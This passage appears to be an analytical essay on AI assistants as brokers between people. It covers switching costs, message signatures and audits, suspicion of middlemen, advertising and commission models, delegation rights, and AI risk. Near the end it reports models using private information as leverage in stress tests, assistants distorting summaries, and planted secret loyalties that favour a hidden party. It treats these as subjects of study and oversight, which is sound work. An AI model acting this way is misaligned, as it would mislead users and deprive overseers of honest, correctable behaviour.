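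Amazon has since turned to contract law. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, it filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that using unauthorised agents broke the conditions they had accepted.

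Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also raises security concerns, including that Muse appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords. An agent with access to someone's account carries risks, but the appeals court found Amazon's security concerns about Perplexity unconvincing. Amazon also complains that agents skip the personalised parts of its pages. That complaint fits the commercial motives that Lin and colleagues describe.

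The Muse block shows that winning in court may do little for an agent's developer. Unless the law gives users a right to choose their own agent, a platform can try to keep agents out by technical means, though it will lose some orders. If the agents do get in, shoppers will depend somewhat less on Amazon but more on the agent's developer.

### What keeps people with an AI intermediary

Stored memory is probably the most obvious reason to stay with an assistant. Suppose Nadia's assistant has learned which of her café's suppliers deliver late and which will accept payment at the end of the month. Teaching a new assistant this would take her five hours, and she values her time at £20 an hour. If she expects to need an assistant for two more years, the £100 cost of switching comes to about £4 a month, so her present operator can charge that much more than an equally good rival before switching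 is worthwhile.

Switching is harder if other people have to move too. If Nadia's assistant sends ordinary email, she can replace it without telling anyone. But if her thirty suppliers deal with her inside one operator's private messaging system, she has to persuade them to switch or keep paying for the old system. Even a supplier who dislikes the operator may refuse to move until the other cafés do.

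Habit can keep a user with an AI intermediary even after switching has become easy, because she may never compare prices. But a sudden price rise or a day without service may prompt her to consider alternatives. An operator that relies on habit therefore has a reason to raise its price in small steps.

A loss of skill may be harder to reverse. If direct ties lapse while an assistant handles every call, Nadia may forget who to call at the flour mill and how to argue about a late delivery. Each direct deal then takes her longer and produces a worse result, which raises *d* in the formula for the highest fee. It is unclear how quickly this happens, but someone who negotiated for twenty years before getting an assistant will probably lose less than someone who never learned.

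### What makes it easier to leave

Cheap rival models help only if they can reach the same people. Nadia can replace an email-writing assistant in an afternoon, because any assistant can email the mill. A user who wants an agent to shop on Amazon gains nothing from a cheaper model if Amazon blocks the agent. Open access to the other party can therefore matter more than the price of the model when someone wants to bypass a broker.

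Exportable data reduces the cost of switching. If Nadia can transfer her assistant's notes and spend one hour correcting them instead of five teaching a new assistant, the extra charge she would put up with before switching falls from about £4 to 80p a month. The new assistant must be able to use the notes, and she may have to remove anything suppliers told her in confidence. The notes also don't include what the old operator learned by comparing thousands of cafés, so the operator may keep an information advantage after she leaves.

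### Checking what the intermediary passes on

Nadia and Tomasz, the builder, can limit what their assistants change and still keep using them. Her phone could attach a digital signature to each message, which is a code calculated from the exact text and a secret key. Tomasz's phone can check the signature with a matching public key. If an assistant has changed "may be damp" to "is damp" in the signed text, the check fails.

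This works only if Tomasz has the right public key. An operator that supplied the keys for both of them could alter a message and sign it again, so they should exchange keys when they meet at the café. Tomasz also can't use a signature to detect a message that never arrived. If Nadia's phone adds a number to each message before signing it, he will see that 15 is missing when 16 follows 14. But if 15 was the last message she sent, he won't notice until she sends another.

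A signed original also helps little if Tomasz reads only the summary. Suppose his assistant distorts one summary in twenty. If he compares ten random summaries with the originals, he has about a 40% chance of finding at least one distortion. To raise that chance to 90%, he would have to check 45, which is more emails than he gets in a day.

A second assistant could compare every summary with its original in seconds. It should preferably run on a different model, because two copies of the same model may both treat "is damp" as a fair summary of "may be damp". Even different models can share a bias, such as the bias towards certainty that Belem and colleagues found. Tomasz would also have to let a second company see all his messages in order to limit the first company's control.

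Checking protects the parties from false or distorted messages, but it doesn't give them another path to each other. The sole intermediary in the London trading experiment took 99% of the gain without having to deceive anyone.

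## What does suspicion cost a broker?

Signatures and random checks would help Nadia and Tomasz catch an assistant that misrepresents them, but people often distrust a go-between who has done nothing wrong. A human broker under suspicion can lose information, income and sometimes safety. Suspicion may restrain an AI intermediary much less, because people can distrust AI and still use it.

### Why people distrust the person in the middle

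Suppose an estate agent learns that a seller has to move by June and that a buyer could pay another £10,000. The agent needs to know this to arrange a sale, but each secret is worth money to the other side. If the agent also buys houses for himself, he may gain when the sale falls through and the seller becomes desperate.

*Agents of Order?* (De Jong, Berenschot and colleagues, 2023) introduces a collection of studies of brokers who connect marginalised communities with governments, companies and armies. It describes a broker as the agent of two principals, whose interests often conflict. Researchers have repeatedly called brokers "Janus-faced", after the two-faced Roman god, and many studies describe brokers who present themselves as selfless while profiting from their contacts.

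Honest brokers face suspicion too. In Faculti's *When brokerage between friendship cliques endangers trust* (2021), Martin Kilduff discusses people who belong to several separate groups of friends at work. Their friends expect openness and favouritism, but their jobs require discretion and neutrality. Someone who keeps one group's secret from another is behaving well as a colleague, but friends in the second group may feel betrayed.

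Suspicious contacts tell the broker less and may also resist what she proposes. *License to Broker* (Zhang, Aven and Kleinbaum, 2024) cites Iorio's finding that people are less likely to accept ideas from those they see as brokers. At the electronics company Burt studied, judges rated brokers' ideas more highly, but they didn't know whose ideas they were reading. A broker may therefore have better ideas than her colleagues but more trouble getting anyone to adopt them.

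Zhang and colleagues also studied why suspicion falls more heavily on some brokers than others. They combined personnel records, email data and monthly sales figures from a large American financial institution. Women gained less from brokerage than men, but this difference disappeared among women who had moved between units. The researchers suggest that a move gives a woman an innocent explanation for knowing people in both units, so she seems less likely to have set out to exploit the gap between them. They compared movers with similar employees who hadn't moved, though the two groups may still have differed in ways the records didn't capture.

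An AI assistant often has an equally innocent reason for being in the middle, since an employer installed it or a user asked for its help. But that doesn't explain what anyone does with the information it receives.

### Brokers in Chinese technology firms

Suspicion may also cost brokers money. Xiao and Tsui (2007), in *When brokers may not work*, surveyed employees' networks in four Chinese high-tech companies. Some had a stronger "high-commitment" culture, which encouraged employees to invest in one another and share what they knew. The stronger this culture was, the more structural holes harmed employees' careers, as measured by outcomes such as salary and bonuses. In the high-commitment companies, people who filled structural holes by bringing colleagues together did better.

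Xiao and Tsui argue that colleagues in such a company see a broker's control as a breach of the cooperative spirit. The broker's information advantage also shrinks, because when people share freely, the broker hears little before others do. This second effect doesn't require distrust, so suspicion can't explain all of the lost pay.

They also argue that China's collectivist culture weakens the benefits of brokerage in general, but later research has challenged this. *Comparative significance of guanxi* discusses Burt and Burzynska's analysis of large surveys from China, Europe and the United States, which linked brokerage to business success about equally in China and the West. *Bridges, brokers and boundary spanners in collaborative networks*, a review, reports that Luo found go-betweens in Chinese and Taiwanese technology firms to be *more* trusted than their colleagues. A company's culture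 therefore probably matters more than its country, but four companies are too few to be sure.

### Jewish middlemen in the Russian Empire

Distrusted intermediaries have sometimes suffered far worse than lost pay. *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence* (Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya, 2020) studies mob attacks on Jews, known as pogroms, in the Pale of Settlement between 1800 and 1927. The Pale was the western region of the Russian Empire where the law had confined most of the empire's Jews.

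Pogroms broke out when an economic shock, such as a bad harvest, coincided with political turmoil, mainly in places where Jews dominated moneylending and grain trading. If mobs had simply blamed Jews for every misfortune, shocks in peaceful times should also have led to violence, and local Jews' occupations should have mattered less.

Grosfeld and colleagues explain the pattern through debt. In stable times, lenders usually postponed or forgave the debts of customers who had a bad year, because both sides expected to do business again. During political turmoil, borrowers couldn't credibly promise to pay later, so lenders and traders had to demand their money at once. Their relationship with borrowers broke down, and violence followed.

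This suggests that resentment of a middleman can stay hidden for years while both sides expect to need each other, so years without conflict are poor evidence of trust. It does not make the lenders responsible for the violence. Hostility to Jews was much older than these debts, so the explanation accounts better for when and where mobs attacked than for why people were willing to attack their neighbours.

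### Three ways to make brokerage more stable

*Stabilizing brokerage* (Golub, Stovel and Meyersson Milgrom, 2011) argues that brokerage is fragile but that three arrangements can steady it: social isolation, broker capture and organizational grafting. It argues that each depends on supporting institutions.

**Isolation** separates the broker socially from the parties, so neither has to worry that the broker is related to the other. Outsiders may also take up brokerage because they have few other opportunities. *Bridging the parochial divide* describes how marginal figures in American-Italian mafia families looked for money outside the networks and industries the families controlled. But an isolated broker may have nobody to defend them when relations turn bad.

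The company that runs an AI system has investors, business partners and favoured customers, even though the system itself has no relatives. The company can isolate the system further by deleting its memory after every conversation, but this does little to reassure Tomasz if the company also sells damp-proofing.

**Capture** means that the broker becomes attached to one side. This can be stable if everyone knows which side, but it is less so if the broker changes sides gradually. De Jong and colleagues describe a Muslim broker in Sri Lanka who was known for looking after his community but depended on one powerful patron. His efforts to please the patron slowly alienated the people he had grown up with. An assistant that works for its user but depends on advertisers for income could gradually change sides in the same way.

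Capture also protects a broker only while the stronger side needs it. Western armies in Afghanistan treated their local interpreters fairly well while there were few of them. The interpreters became closely associated with the armies, and so depended on them, while the armies built up a large reserve of replacements. In de Jong and colleagues' account, this created the conditions for the armies to betray the interpreters. An operator can replace an AI model even more easily, and the model's user may hardly notice.

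**Grafting** builds the brokerage into an organisation. For example, an association of cafés and bakeries could run an AI intermediary for its members. Staff from both trades would decide what it may pass on, and either side could inspect its records. Golub and colleagues suggest that grafting may be the most stable arrangement but also the most demanding. The association would have to pay for the system, settle disputes between the two trades and employ someone who could tell whether the software followed its rules.

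Medieval towns had another way to make brokers easier to trust, which was to regulate them. Boerner and Quint's *Medieval matching markets* studies towns where brokers who matched buyers with sellers could not trade on their own behalf and were limited in what information they could disclose. They had to serve rich and poor, locals and foreigners, for a fee set in advance, usually a fixed amount per unit sold or a fixed share of the price.

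Most of these rules would suit an AI intermediary. Under them, its operator could not sell bread in competition with the bakers, tell one baker what another charges, or take a larger fee for recommending a particular bakery. Taking a share of the price would still give the operator a small reason to prefer expensive bread. Operators might voluntarily accept some limits if their influence depends on looking neutral, as it did for the government bodies in American health policy. But there is little reason to trust a promise of neutrality unless someone outside the company can check it.

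### What people lose by admitting that they used AI

Some of the suspicion that AI arouses falls on the people who use it. Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people consistently trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

Datbot's *AI transparency with customers*, a software vendor's account of the research, reports that investors' trust in an advertiser fell by 18% when they learned that AI had helped to make an advertisement. Clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. In both cases the work itself was the same. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, though it fell less among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

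In a second article, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) examined why disclosing AI use lowers trust. They analysed written interviews and then ran an experiment in which people read about someone who did or didn't disclose AI use. Disclosure made the person's way of working seem less normal, which made the person seem less committed, then less authentic, and so less trustworthy. The participants seem to have worried more about laziness and insincerity than about whose side the AI was on. These experiments are therefore weak evidence of how people would react to an assistant that carries advertising or bargains for the other party.

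They do show who may lose trust when people are suspicious of AI. If Nadia tells Tomasz that an assistant wrote her email, he may trust her less, while the assistant's operator loses nothing. That gives her a reason to keep quiet, although Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. Suppose she would lose 18 points of trust by admitting it and 30 by being found out. If she cares only about trust, hiding it is better for her unless the chance of exposure is above 60%. While it stays hidden, Tomasz doesn't know there is an intermediary to be suspicious of.

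In an article for the University of Arizona, the researchers write that it is unclear whether the penalty will shrink as AI becomes more common.

### Do people use AI that they distrust?

Surveys seem to show that people distrust AI and use it anyway. Only 32% of Americans said they trusted AI in Edelman's 2025 survey, according to Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma*. Schilke and Reimann cite other surveys in which 20% to 40% of Americans regularly used AI at work.

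These figures are weaker evidence of a contradiction than they seem. If 40% use AI at work and 32% trust it, at least 8% use it without trusting it. But if only 20% use it, all of them could be among the 32% who trust it. The surveys also measure different things, since someone may distrust "AI" in general and still trust a program to summarise an email.

Studies that recorded both what people wanted and what they did provide better evidence. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, for example, the British writers did not edit the AI's text any more after being warned about an effect that most of them disliked. According to Datbot, Reimann also found that people who used AI frequently still lost trust in others who disclosed using it. That isn't necessarily hypocrisy, because people know how carefully they checked their own work but not how carefully a stranger did.

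Convenience can explain a lot of this behaviour. Suppose the assistant summarises Tomasz's forty daily emails and saves him a minute on each. If his time is worth £30 an hour, that saves him £20 a day. If one summary in twenty misleads him, he gets two misleading summaries a day, and he should keep using the assistant unless they cost him more than £10 each on average. So it can make sense for him to use the assistant even if he is right to distrust it.

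But this calculation works only if he notices his losses. If he notices one misleading summary in four, he will keep the assistant until each one costs him £40, at which point he is losing £80 a day and saving £20.

People put up with some human brokers because they have no alternative. De Jong and colleagues cite research on Argentine neighbourhoods where one political party dominated. Its brokers could threaten to cut off residents' state benefits, so residents stayed loyal whatever they thought of the brokers. In Indian slums with brokers from different parties, by contrast, residents could take their problems and votes to someone else. Neighbourhoods with more of these brokers were generally more successful at getting public money for local services.

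This explanation fits some AI intermediaries better than others. Nadia can write her own emails, so if she keeps an assistant she distrusts, convenience is the more likely reason. But if an employer uses AI to screen résumés, a job applicant can avoid the system only by not applying, however much she distrusts it.

Some people may also believe that a machine has no interests. Darden describes one camp of readers of AI-written news who think machines might be more accurate because they have no bias or emotion. Someone who thinks this way might tell an assistant things she would never tell an estate agent. Even if the belief is true of the software, it could still mislead her, because the company that receives her messages has interests.

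Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time. They could tell some users that the assistant's operator earns a commission from sellers, offer others an equally good rival assistant, and make the assistant slower for a third group. If users who learned of the commission left only when they had a rival to switch to, a lack of alternatives would be keeping the rest. If they stayed but stopped revealing the highest price they would pay, suspicion would be reducing the operator's information advantage without reducing use.

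### When suspicion restrains an intermediary

People can usually withhold information from a broker more easily than they can do without one. If Tomasz suspects that his assistant's operator shares what it learns, he can keep quiet about his free Monday and still use the assistant to translate Nadia's emails. The operator loses part of its information advantage but keeps its control over the translation. If he can't read English and has no other translator, his suspicion does little to protect him from a false translation.

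Suspicion must also fall on the broker to harm it. Suppose the assistant changes Nadia's "may be damp" to "is damp", and Tomasz brings expensive equipment to a dry floor. He will probably blame Nadia for exaggerating, and she will think he misread her. They then have reason to trust each other less, but no reason to replace the assistant.

An operator has most to fear when a distortion is easy to recognise and users can leave at once. If Nadia's assistant recommended the same expensive flour mill every week, she could compare prices and switch the same day. The operator could avoid this by favouring the mill only when its price was within 2% of the cheapest. Nadia might suspect something, but she would have almost nothing to complain about on any one order.

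## Does the gain go to the AI system, its developer or its operator?

If Nadia's assistant quietly favours one flour mill, somebody presumably profits from the extra orders. With a human broker it would be obvious who, but an AI system has no bank account and follows instructions from its developer and its operator.

### Who gives the orders, and who can replace whom

Suppose a small company sells an ordering assistant to cafés. The assistant runs on a model that the company rents from a large developer. Nadia pays a subscription, and the mills pay a commission on what she orders.

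| Party | What it decides | Whom it can replace | What it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Wording, ranking and omissions, within its instructions | Nobody | Nothing |
| Developer | How the model normally behaves and what it refuses to do | The model, with a new version | Fees from the operator |
| Operator | Which mills the assistant contacts and favours | The developer, if another model can do the job | Nadia's subscription and the mills' commissions |
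| User | What to order, and whether to take the advice | The operator, if a rival can reach the same mills | Flour, and some free time |

Suppose the operator collects £200 a month from each café and its mills, and pays the developer £20 of that for the model. If several developers offer good enough models, a developer that asked for £100 would lose the operator's business. If only one model can do the work, its developer can raise the price until the operator barely covers its other costs. If ten operators sell much the same assistant, they will probably undercut one another, so some of the gain goes to the cafés.

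The London trading experiment also supports this conclusion, since essential intermediaries took most of the intermediaries' combined earnings. A developer and an operator are two intermediaries in the same chain, so the one that is harder to replace should get more. When one company is both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, it doesn't have to split the gain between developer and operator with another company.

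Knowing whose instructions a system follows helped to decide whether it represented the furniture firm, but it doesn't establish who profits. An operator can fully control what its assistant tells people and still pay most of the income to the developer.

### How assistants earn money

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). It comes from consumer subscriptions, sales to businesses, fees from developers who build on its models and, since early 2026, advertising.

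Advertising is growing quickly from a low base. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put it at $1 billion a year at the end of August. The company's finance chief later gave figures of $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The last figure may only reflect a few busy days. At $2 billion, advertising would be about 4% of OpenAI's income, or roughly $2 a year for each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users. (The figure for users who actually see advertisements must be higher, because OpenAI planned them only for the free version and the cheapest paid ones.)

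OpenAI chooses each advertisement using the current conversation and, in some countries and with some settings, the person's wider use of ChatGPT. Advertisers can't read the conversations, so OpenAI sells them the use of its information advantage without sharing the information. OpenAI also says that it labels advertisements clearly and that they don't influence ChatGPT's answers. If so, advertisers can pay to appear beside an answer but not to change it. Outsiders could partly check this by asking ChatGPT about the same products before and after a seller starts advertising.

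Anthropic has kept advertisements out of its Claude assistant and relies on subscriptions and contracts with businesses. *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who can't sleep. An assistant would explore possible causes such as stress and habits, but one funded by advertisers would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even advertisements kept separate from the assistant's answers give a company a reason to keep people chatting for longer, when the most useful conversation may be a short one.

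Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) describes Anthropic's advertisements with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude". Subscriptions and usage fees also create incentives that don't always suit the user. A company that sells subscriptions earns more if customers come to depend on its assistant, and one that charges for each use earns more if the assistant stays in a deal that two people could have finished themselves. But neither company has a reason to prefer one flour mill to another, so both avoid the conflict of interest that would bother Nadia most.

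### Why OpenAI gave up on Instant Checkout

OpenAI also tried to earn a commission. Its Instant Checkout feature, launched in September 2025, let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT. The seller paid a fee and the shopper paid nothing extra, according to Marketing Dive. OpenAI said it did not favour products that had Instant Checkout. But when several merchants sold the same product, it ranked them partly by whether they had enabled the feature. A merchant who refused to pay could therefore appear below one who had agreed, as on an ordinary marketplace.

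Few merchants joined Instant Checkout. In early March 2026, Shopify's president said only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools of any kind, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed the feature on 4 March. OpenAI confirmed the change on 24 March in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026). It said the first version had not been flexible enough, so it would let merchants use their own checkouts and focus on helping people find products.

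ChatGPT had an enormous audience but still couldn't become the place where shoppers paid, because merchants could reach the same shoppers through a link to their own websites, where they kept control of the payment and the customer's details. Walmart, for example, now has an app inside ChatGPT that uses Walmart's own accounts, loyalty scheme and payment system. Under the earlier formula, Priya had little reason to pay for ChatGPT's checkout, because nearly all her lamp customers could still find her at her own shop after talking to ChatGPT.

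The lamp maker may still pay for shoppers to hear about her. Most advertising campaigns on ChatGPT now either charge by the click or target people likely to produce a result, such as a sale. OpenAI thus charges sellers at an earlier stage, where it has more power because shoppers who never hear of a lamp can't go to its maker's website.

Ownership may create another divided interest. Forrester reports that Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Amazon could gain both from ChatGPT's success and from orders that ChatGPT sends to its store. A user who knew only about the advertisements would be unaware of this possible conflict, though the agreement is not evidence that the investment has changed any recommendation.

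### What a divided interest costs the client

The classic measure of this problem comes from estate agents. Suppose an American couple have an offer of $400,000 for their house, and waiting would bring 3.7% more, or $14,800. If they pay a 6% commission, they keep about $13,900 of that. Their agent might receive 1.5% of the price after sharing the commission with the buyer's agent and both agencies, so waiting would earn him another $222. To get it, he has to hold more viewings and risk losing the sale, so he may tell the couple to accept the offer.

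Real estate agents are more patient when they sell their own homes than when they sell a client's. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more than their clients' homes and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer, after controlling for the recorded features of each house.

Agents' own houses may also be nicer in ways that a database doesn't record, such as having a new kitchen. In *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, Liu, Nowak and colleagues (2020) added information from the written descriptions of homes for sale and found that the extra price on agents' own homes dissipated. The 3.7% is therefore probably too high, and the true loss to clients might be close to nothing. The agent's incentive exists either way, but it is uncertain how often agents act on it. A reputation for good prices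 may discourage them from doing so by bringing in the next client.

Researchers could run a cleaner test on an AI assistant, because differences between houses wouldn't affect the results. They could give it the same request and the same products a thousand times, changing only whether the operator earns a commission on one of the products. But they would need to know which sellers pay the operator, and the operator might not tell them.

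### Agents that work only for the user

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, want to remove the divided interest. They distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer, who acts for one party, from a go-between who moves between two. They expect most people to get a "platform agent", a go-between that looks like a personal assistant but serves the company that runs it. They expect this because large platforms already have the users and data, and need to recover the billions they have spent on AI.

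Such an agent could strengthen the platform's position in ways a website can't. A guest who liked a flat on Airbnb can sometimes book a second stay directly with the owner, but someone whose agent handles every booking may never learn the owner's name. She may also find it hard to leave an agent that has learned her habits over several years.

Their alternative is an "agent advocate" that acts only for its user and runs on the user's device or in an encrypted private cloud. If Nadia and the mill each had one, the two advocates could negotiate directly, leaving a go-between with much less to charge for. An advocate could also set up a group chat among people who use different messaging services, so that Nadia could leave one without persuading all her friends to move. People would still need some service to match buyers with sellers, but an advocate could watch it for favouritism and switch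 to another if it found any.

To make this possible, Kapoor and colleagues want governments to fund AI models and computing power that no platform controls. They also want regulators to stop platforms from blocking agents, and public or private bodies to set common technical standards.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge the serious objection that companies that make advocates will need profits too. A company could win a million users with a loyal agent, then start selling recommendations once leaving had become a nuisance. They reply that openly available models would let small companies build advocates without a platform's permission. That would give disappointed users somewhere to go, but it wouldn't ensure that any particular company stayed loyal. Even if a company is honest, engineers can't yet guarantee that its agent will do what the user wants.

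An AI advocate for users may be easier to fund than it seems. If advertising brings in a few dollars a year per user, the advocate could replace that income with a small fee, although it would also have to cover the cost of running the model. The temptation to take advertisers' money will grow if they start to pay far more to reach people who are about to buy something expensive.

Kapoor and colleagues also want digital clearinghouses to check transactions between agents for fraud and collusion, and this could create a new broker. They doubt that a clearinghouse would turn into a platform, because it would do only one job. But the sole intermediary in the London experiment also did only one job, and it took nearly all the gain. If every deal had to pass through one clearinghouse, it would be an essential intermediary. Having several competing clearinghouses, or fixing the fee in advance as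 medieval towns did, would be a better protection than limiting a clearinghouse to one job.

### A right to send an agent

An advocate is of little use if platforms can shut it out, as Amazon has tried to do with Perplexity's shopping agent. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask the narrower question of whether a user may have a machine do what she may already do by hand in her account. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to let an automated agent use privileges she already has. She can withdraw that authority at any time, the agent acts in her name, and it can't do anything she couldn't do herself.

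One economic model compares three arrangements in which a user, an agent provider and a platform divide the gain by the Shapley value. This rule gives each party the average of what it adds, taken over all the orders in which the three could join.

Suppose the agent's work is worth 12 when the user, the provider and the platform all cooperate. If the platform can refuse the agent, the work is worth nothing until all three have joined, so each gets 4. If the user has a right to delegate, she and the provider can produce, say, 9 without the platform's help. The platform then adds 3 if it joins last, which happens in a third of the possible orders, and nothing otherwise. Its share, which is its average contribution across those orders, falls to 1, and the other two get 5.5 each.

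Now suppose the user and the provider can make an improvement that would cost them 2.5 and add 3 to what they produce, with or without the platform's help. If the platform can refuse them, it takes a third of the extra 3. That would leave them 2, which is less than the improvement costs, so they don't make it. Economists call this hold-up. With a delegation right, they would keep all 3 and make the improvement.

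But suppose the improvement also leaks other people's messages, which costs those people 1. The total cost is now 3.5, more than the gain of 3, but the user and provider still go ahead because other people bear part of it. Zhang and Xu therefore favour "certified delegation". A platform would have to admit any agent that met checkable requirements, such as clear authorisation from the user, proper records and limits on how much data it collects, but could turn away any other agent. They accept that a platform's control is easier to justify where other people's privacy matters most, as it may on a social network. In their simulations, certification reduced waste compared with the other two arrangements, but they tested only values chosen as illustrations.

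The certificate is the weak point, because whoever writes the requirements inherits some of the platform's power to refuse. If platforms have a large say, they could keep adding tests until only their biggest rivals could afford to pass. Certification also checks whether an agent is safe and authorised, not whether it is loyal, so a certified agent could still take commissions from sellers. In the example, the provider gained as much from the delegation right as the user did. The credentials that Kapoor and colleagues propose could cover loyalty, since they might include a duty to act in the user's interests.

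### Could the system itself gain?

The model receives none of the money, so it could gain only influence over people's decisions or over its own future. To gain that influence as a broker, it would need aims that persist across conversations, enough discretion to pursue them unnoticed, and some protection from being replaced.

Lasting aims don't require memory. Thousands of copies of a model may run at once, and because they share their training, they tend to make similar choices. The hiring models, for example, preferred machine-written summaries across separate decisions. But a consistent tendency is weaker than an aim. Someone with an aim looks for another way when the first is blocked, and nothing in the hiring study suggests that the models would have done so. Tendencies can also disappear with an update, as one shopping agent's preference for the bottom row did. Some models have, however,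 pursued a goal by using private information as leverage, at least in stress tests that researchers set up.

It is much easier to find cases where an AI system makes choices that nobody notices. People barely edited the paragraphs that made them sound more extreme, and a reader can't tell from a fluent summary what it leaves out. The companies that keep the records can check for a pattern in these choices, but only if they think to do so.

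The model is most vulnerable to replacement. An operator can swap one model for another over a weekend, whereas Cosimo's enemies had to exile him. Most of what keeps Nadia with her assistant, such as its notes on her suppliers, belongs to the operator, which would keep it after changing models. The lock-in that protects a company's income therefore does little to protect any particular model from being replaced. A model might have a stronger position if it helped to train its successor and could pass on its tendencies.

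Most evidence about whether current models have dangerous aims comes from the companies that make them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged that the company's models in summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

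METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its own pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

A low rating is only modest reassurance about brokerage, because Anthropic was looking for routes to catastrophe, and a model that slightly favoured some people's letters over others would hardly affect the rating. Anthropic also has to reassess the risk with each stronger model. For now there is good evidence that models have discretion people don't notice, little evidence that they have lasting aims of their own, and almost none that they are protected from replacement.

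### Hidden loyalties

An AI model with no aims of its own could still serve someone else's aims. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that soldiers and officials sometimes refuse. Stalin had to give provincial secretaries reasons to back him, such as jobs and favours, but AI systems doing the same work would not need these incentives.

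One danger they describe is a secret loyalty. A model would appear to work for whoever deployed it while serving someone who had tampered with its training, such as a chief executive or an insider with enough access. If AI systems then did much of the work of building the next generation, they could pass the loyalty on.

Scale makes AI models attractive to a would-be broker. Suppose a model helps 500 public offices choose between pairs of equally good suppliers, and a hidden loyalty makes it pick one company 55% of the time instead of 50%. In an office that makes 40 such choices, the company would win about 22 times instead of 20, which could easily be luck. The offices don't normally compare results, so each would think its own assistant was fair.

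An auditor with everyone's records would see about 11,000 wins out of 20,000 instead of the expected 10,000, a gap that would almost never occur by chance. A hidden loyalty is more valuable at this scale, but it can be easier to detect. It is also hard to keep secret inside a large company, and a loyalty in one developer's model can't affect offices that use another's. Davidson and colleagues want developers to guard against tampering and test for secret loyalties before a model is widely used.

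The audit would fail if the loyalty affected the model's behaviour only once, for instance on the day of a disputed election, or if the only company with all the records had planted the loyalty. Davidson and colleagues base their argument on what insiders could do and why they might want to, rather than on a known case, so it supports letting outsiders inspect models more than it supports assuming that existing models are compromised.

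### Losing influence with nobody to blame

Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that people could lose influence even if nobody plots to take it from them and no AI system seeks power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, they need people less. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less to fear from a strike. Each decision to replace people with AI may be sensible for whoever makes it, and a business that refuses may lose out to competitors.

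Nadia saves an hour a week by letting an agent deal with the flour mill, and the mill saves a clerk's wages. Both choices are sensible, but if every café and mill does the same, the agents will settle what counts as a normal price or a reasonable delay, and an owner who wants something unusual may find nobody at the mill to ask. The operators would collect their fees, and she would lose her say even if nobody intended it.

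People might use the same technology to gain influence. Nadia's assistant could read a 90-page plan to close her street to deliveries, which she would never have opened, and help two hundred other café owners object to it. The owners could still vote, and could insist that a person at the council hear them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that competition will erode such arrangements, but councils don't compete for customers as mills do, so public bodies may be able to keep them for longer.

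But the council may also have an assistant. If that assistant condenses the two hundred objections into a paragraph and the councillors read only the summary, Nadia's influence depends on a system she can't instruct, replace or stop paying for.
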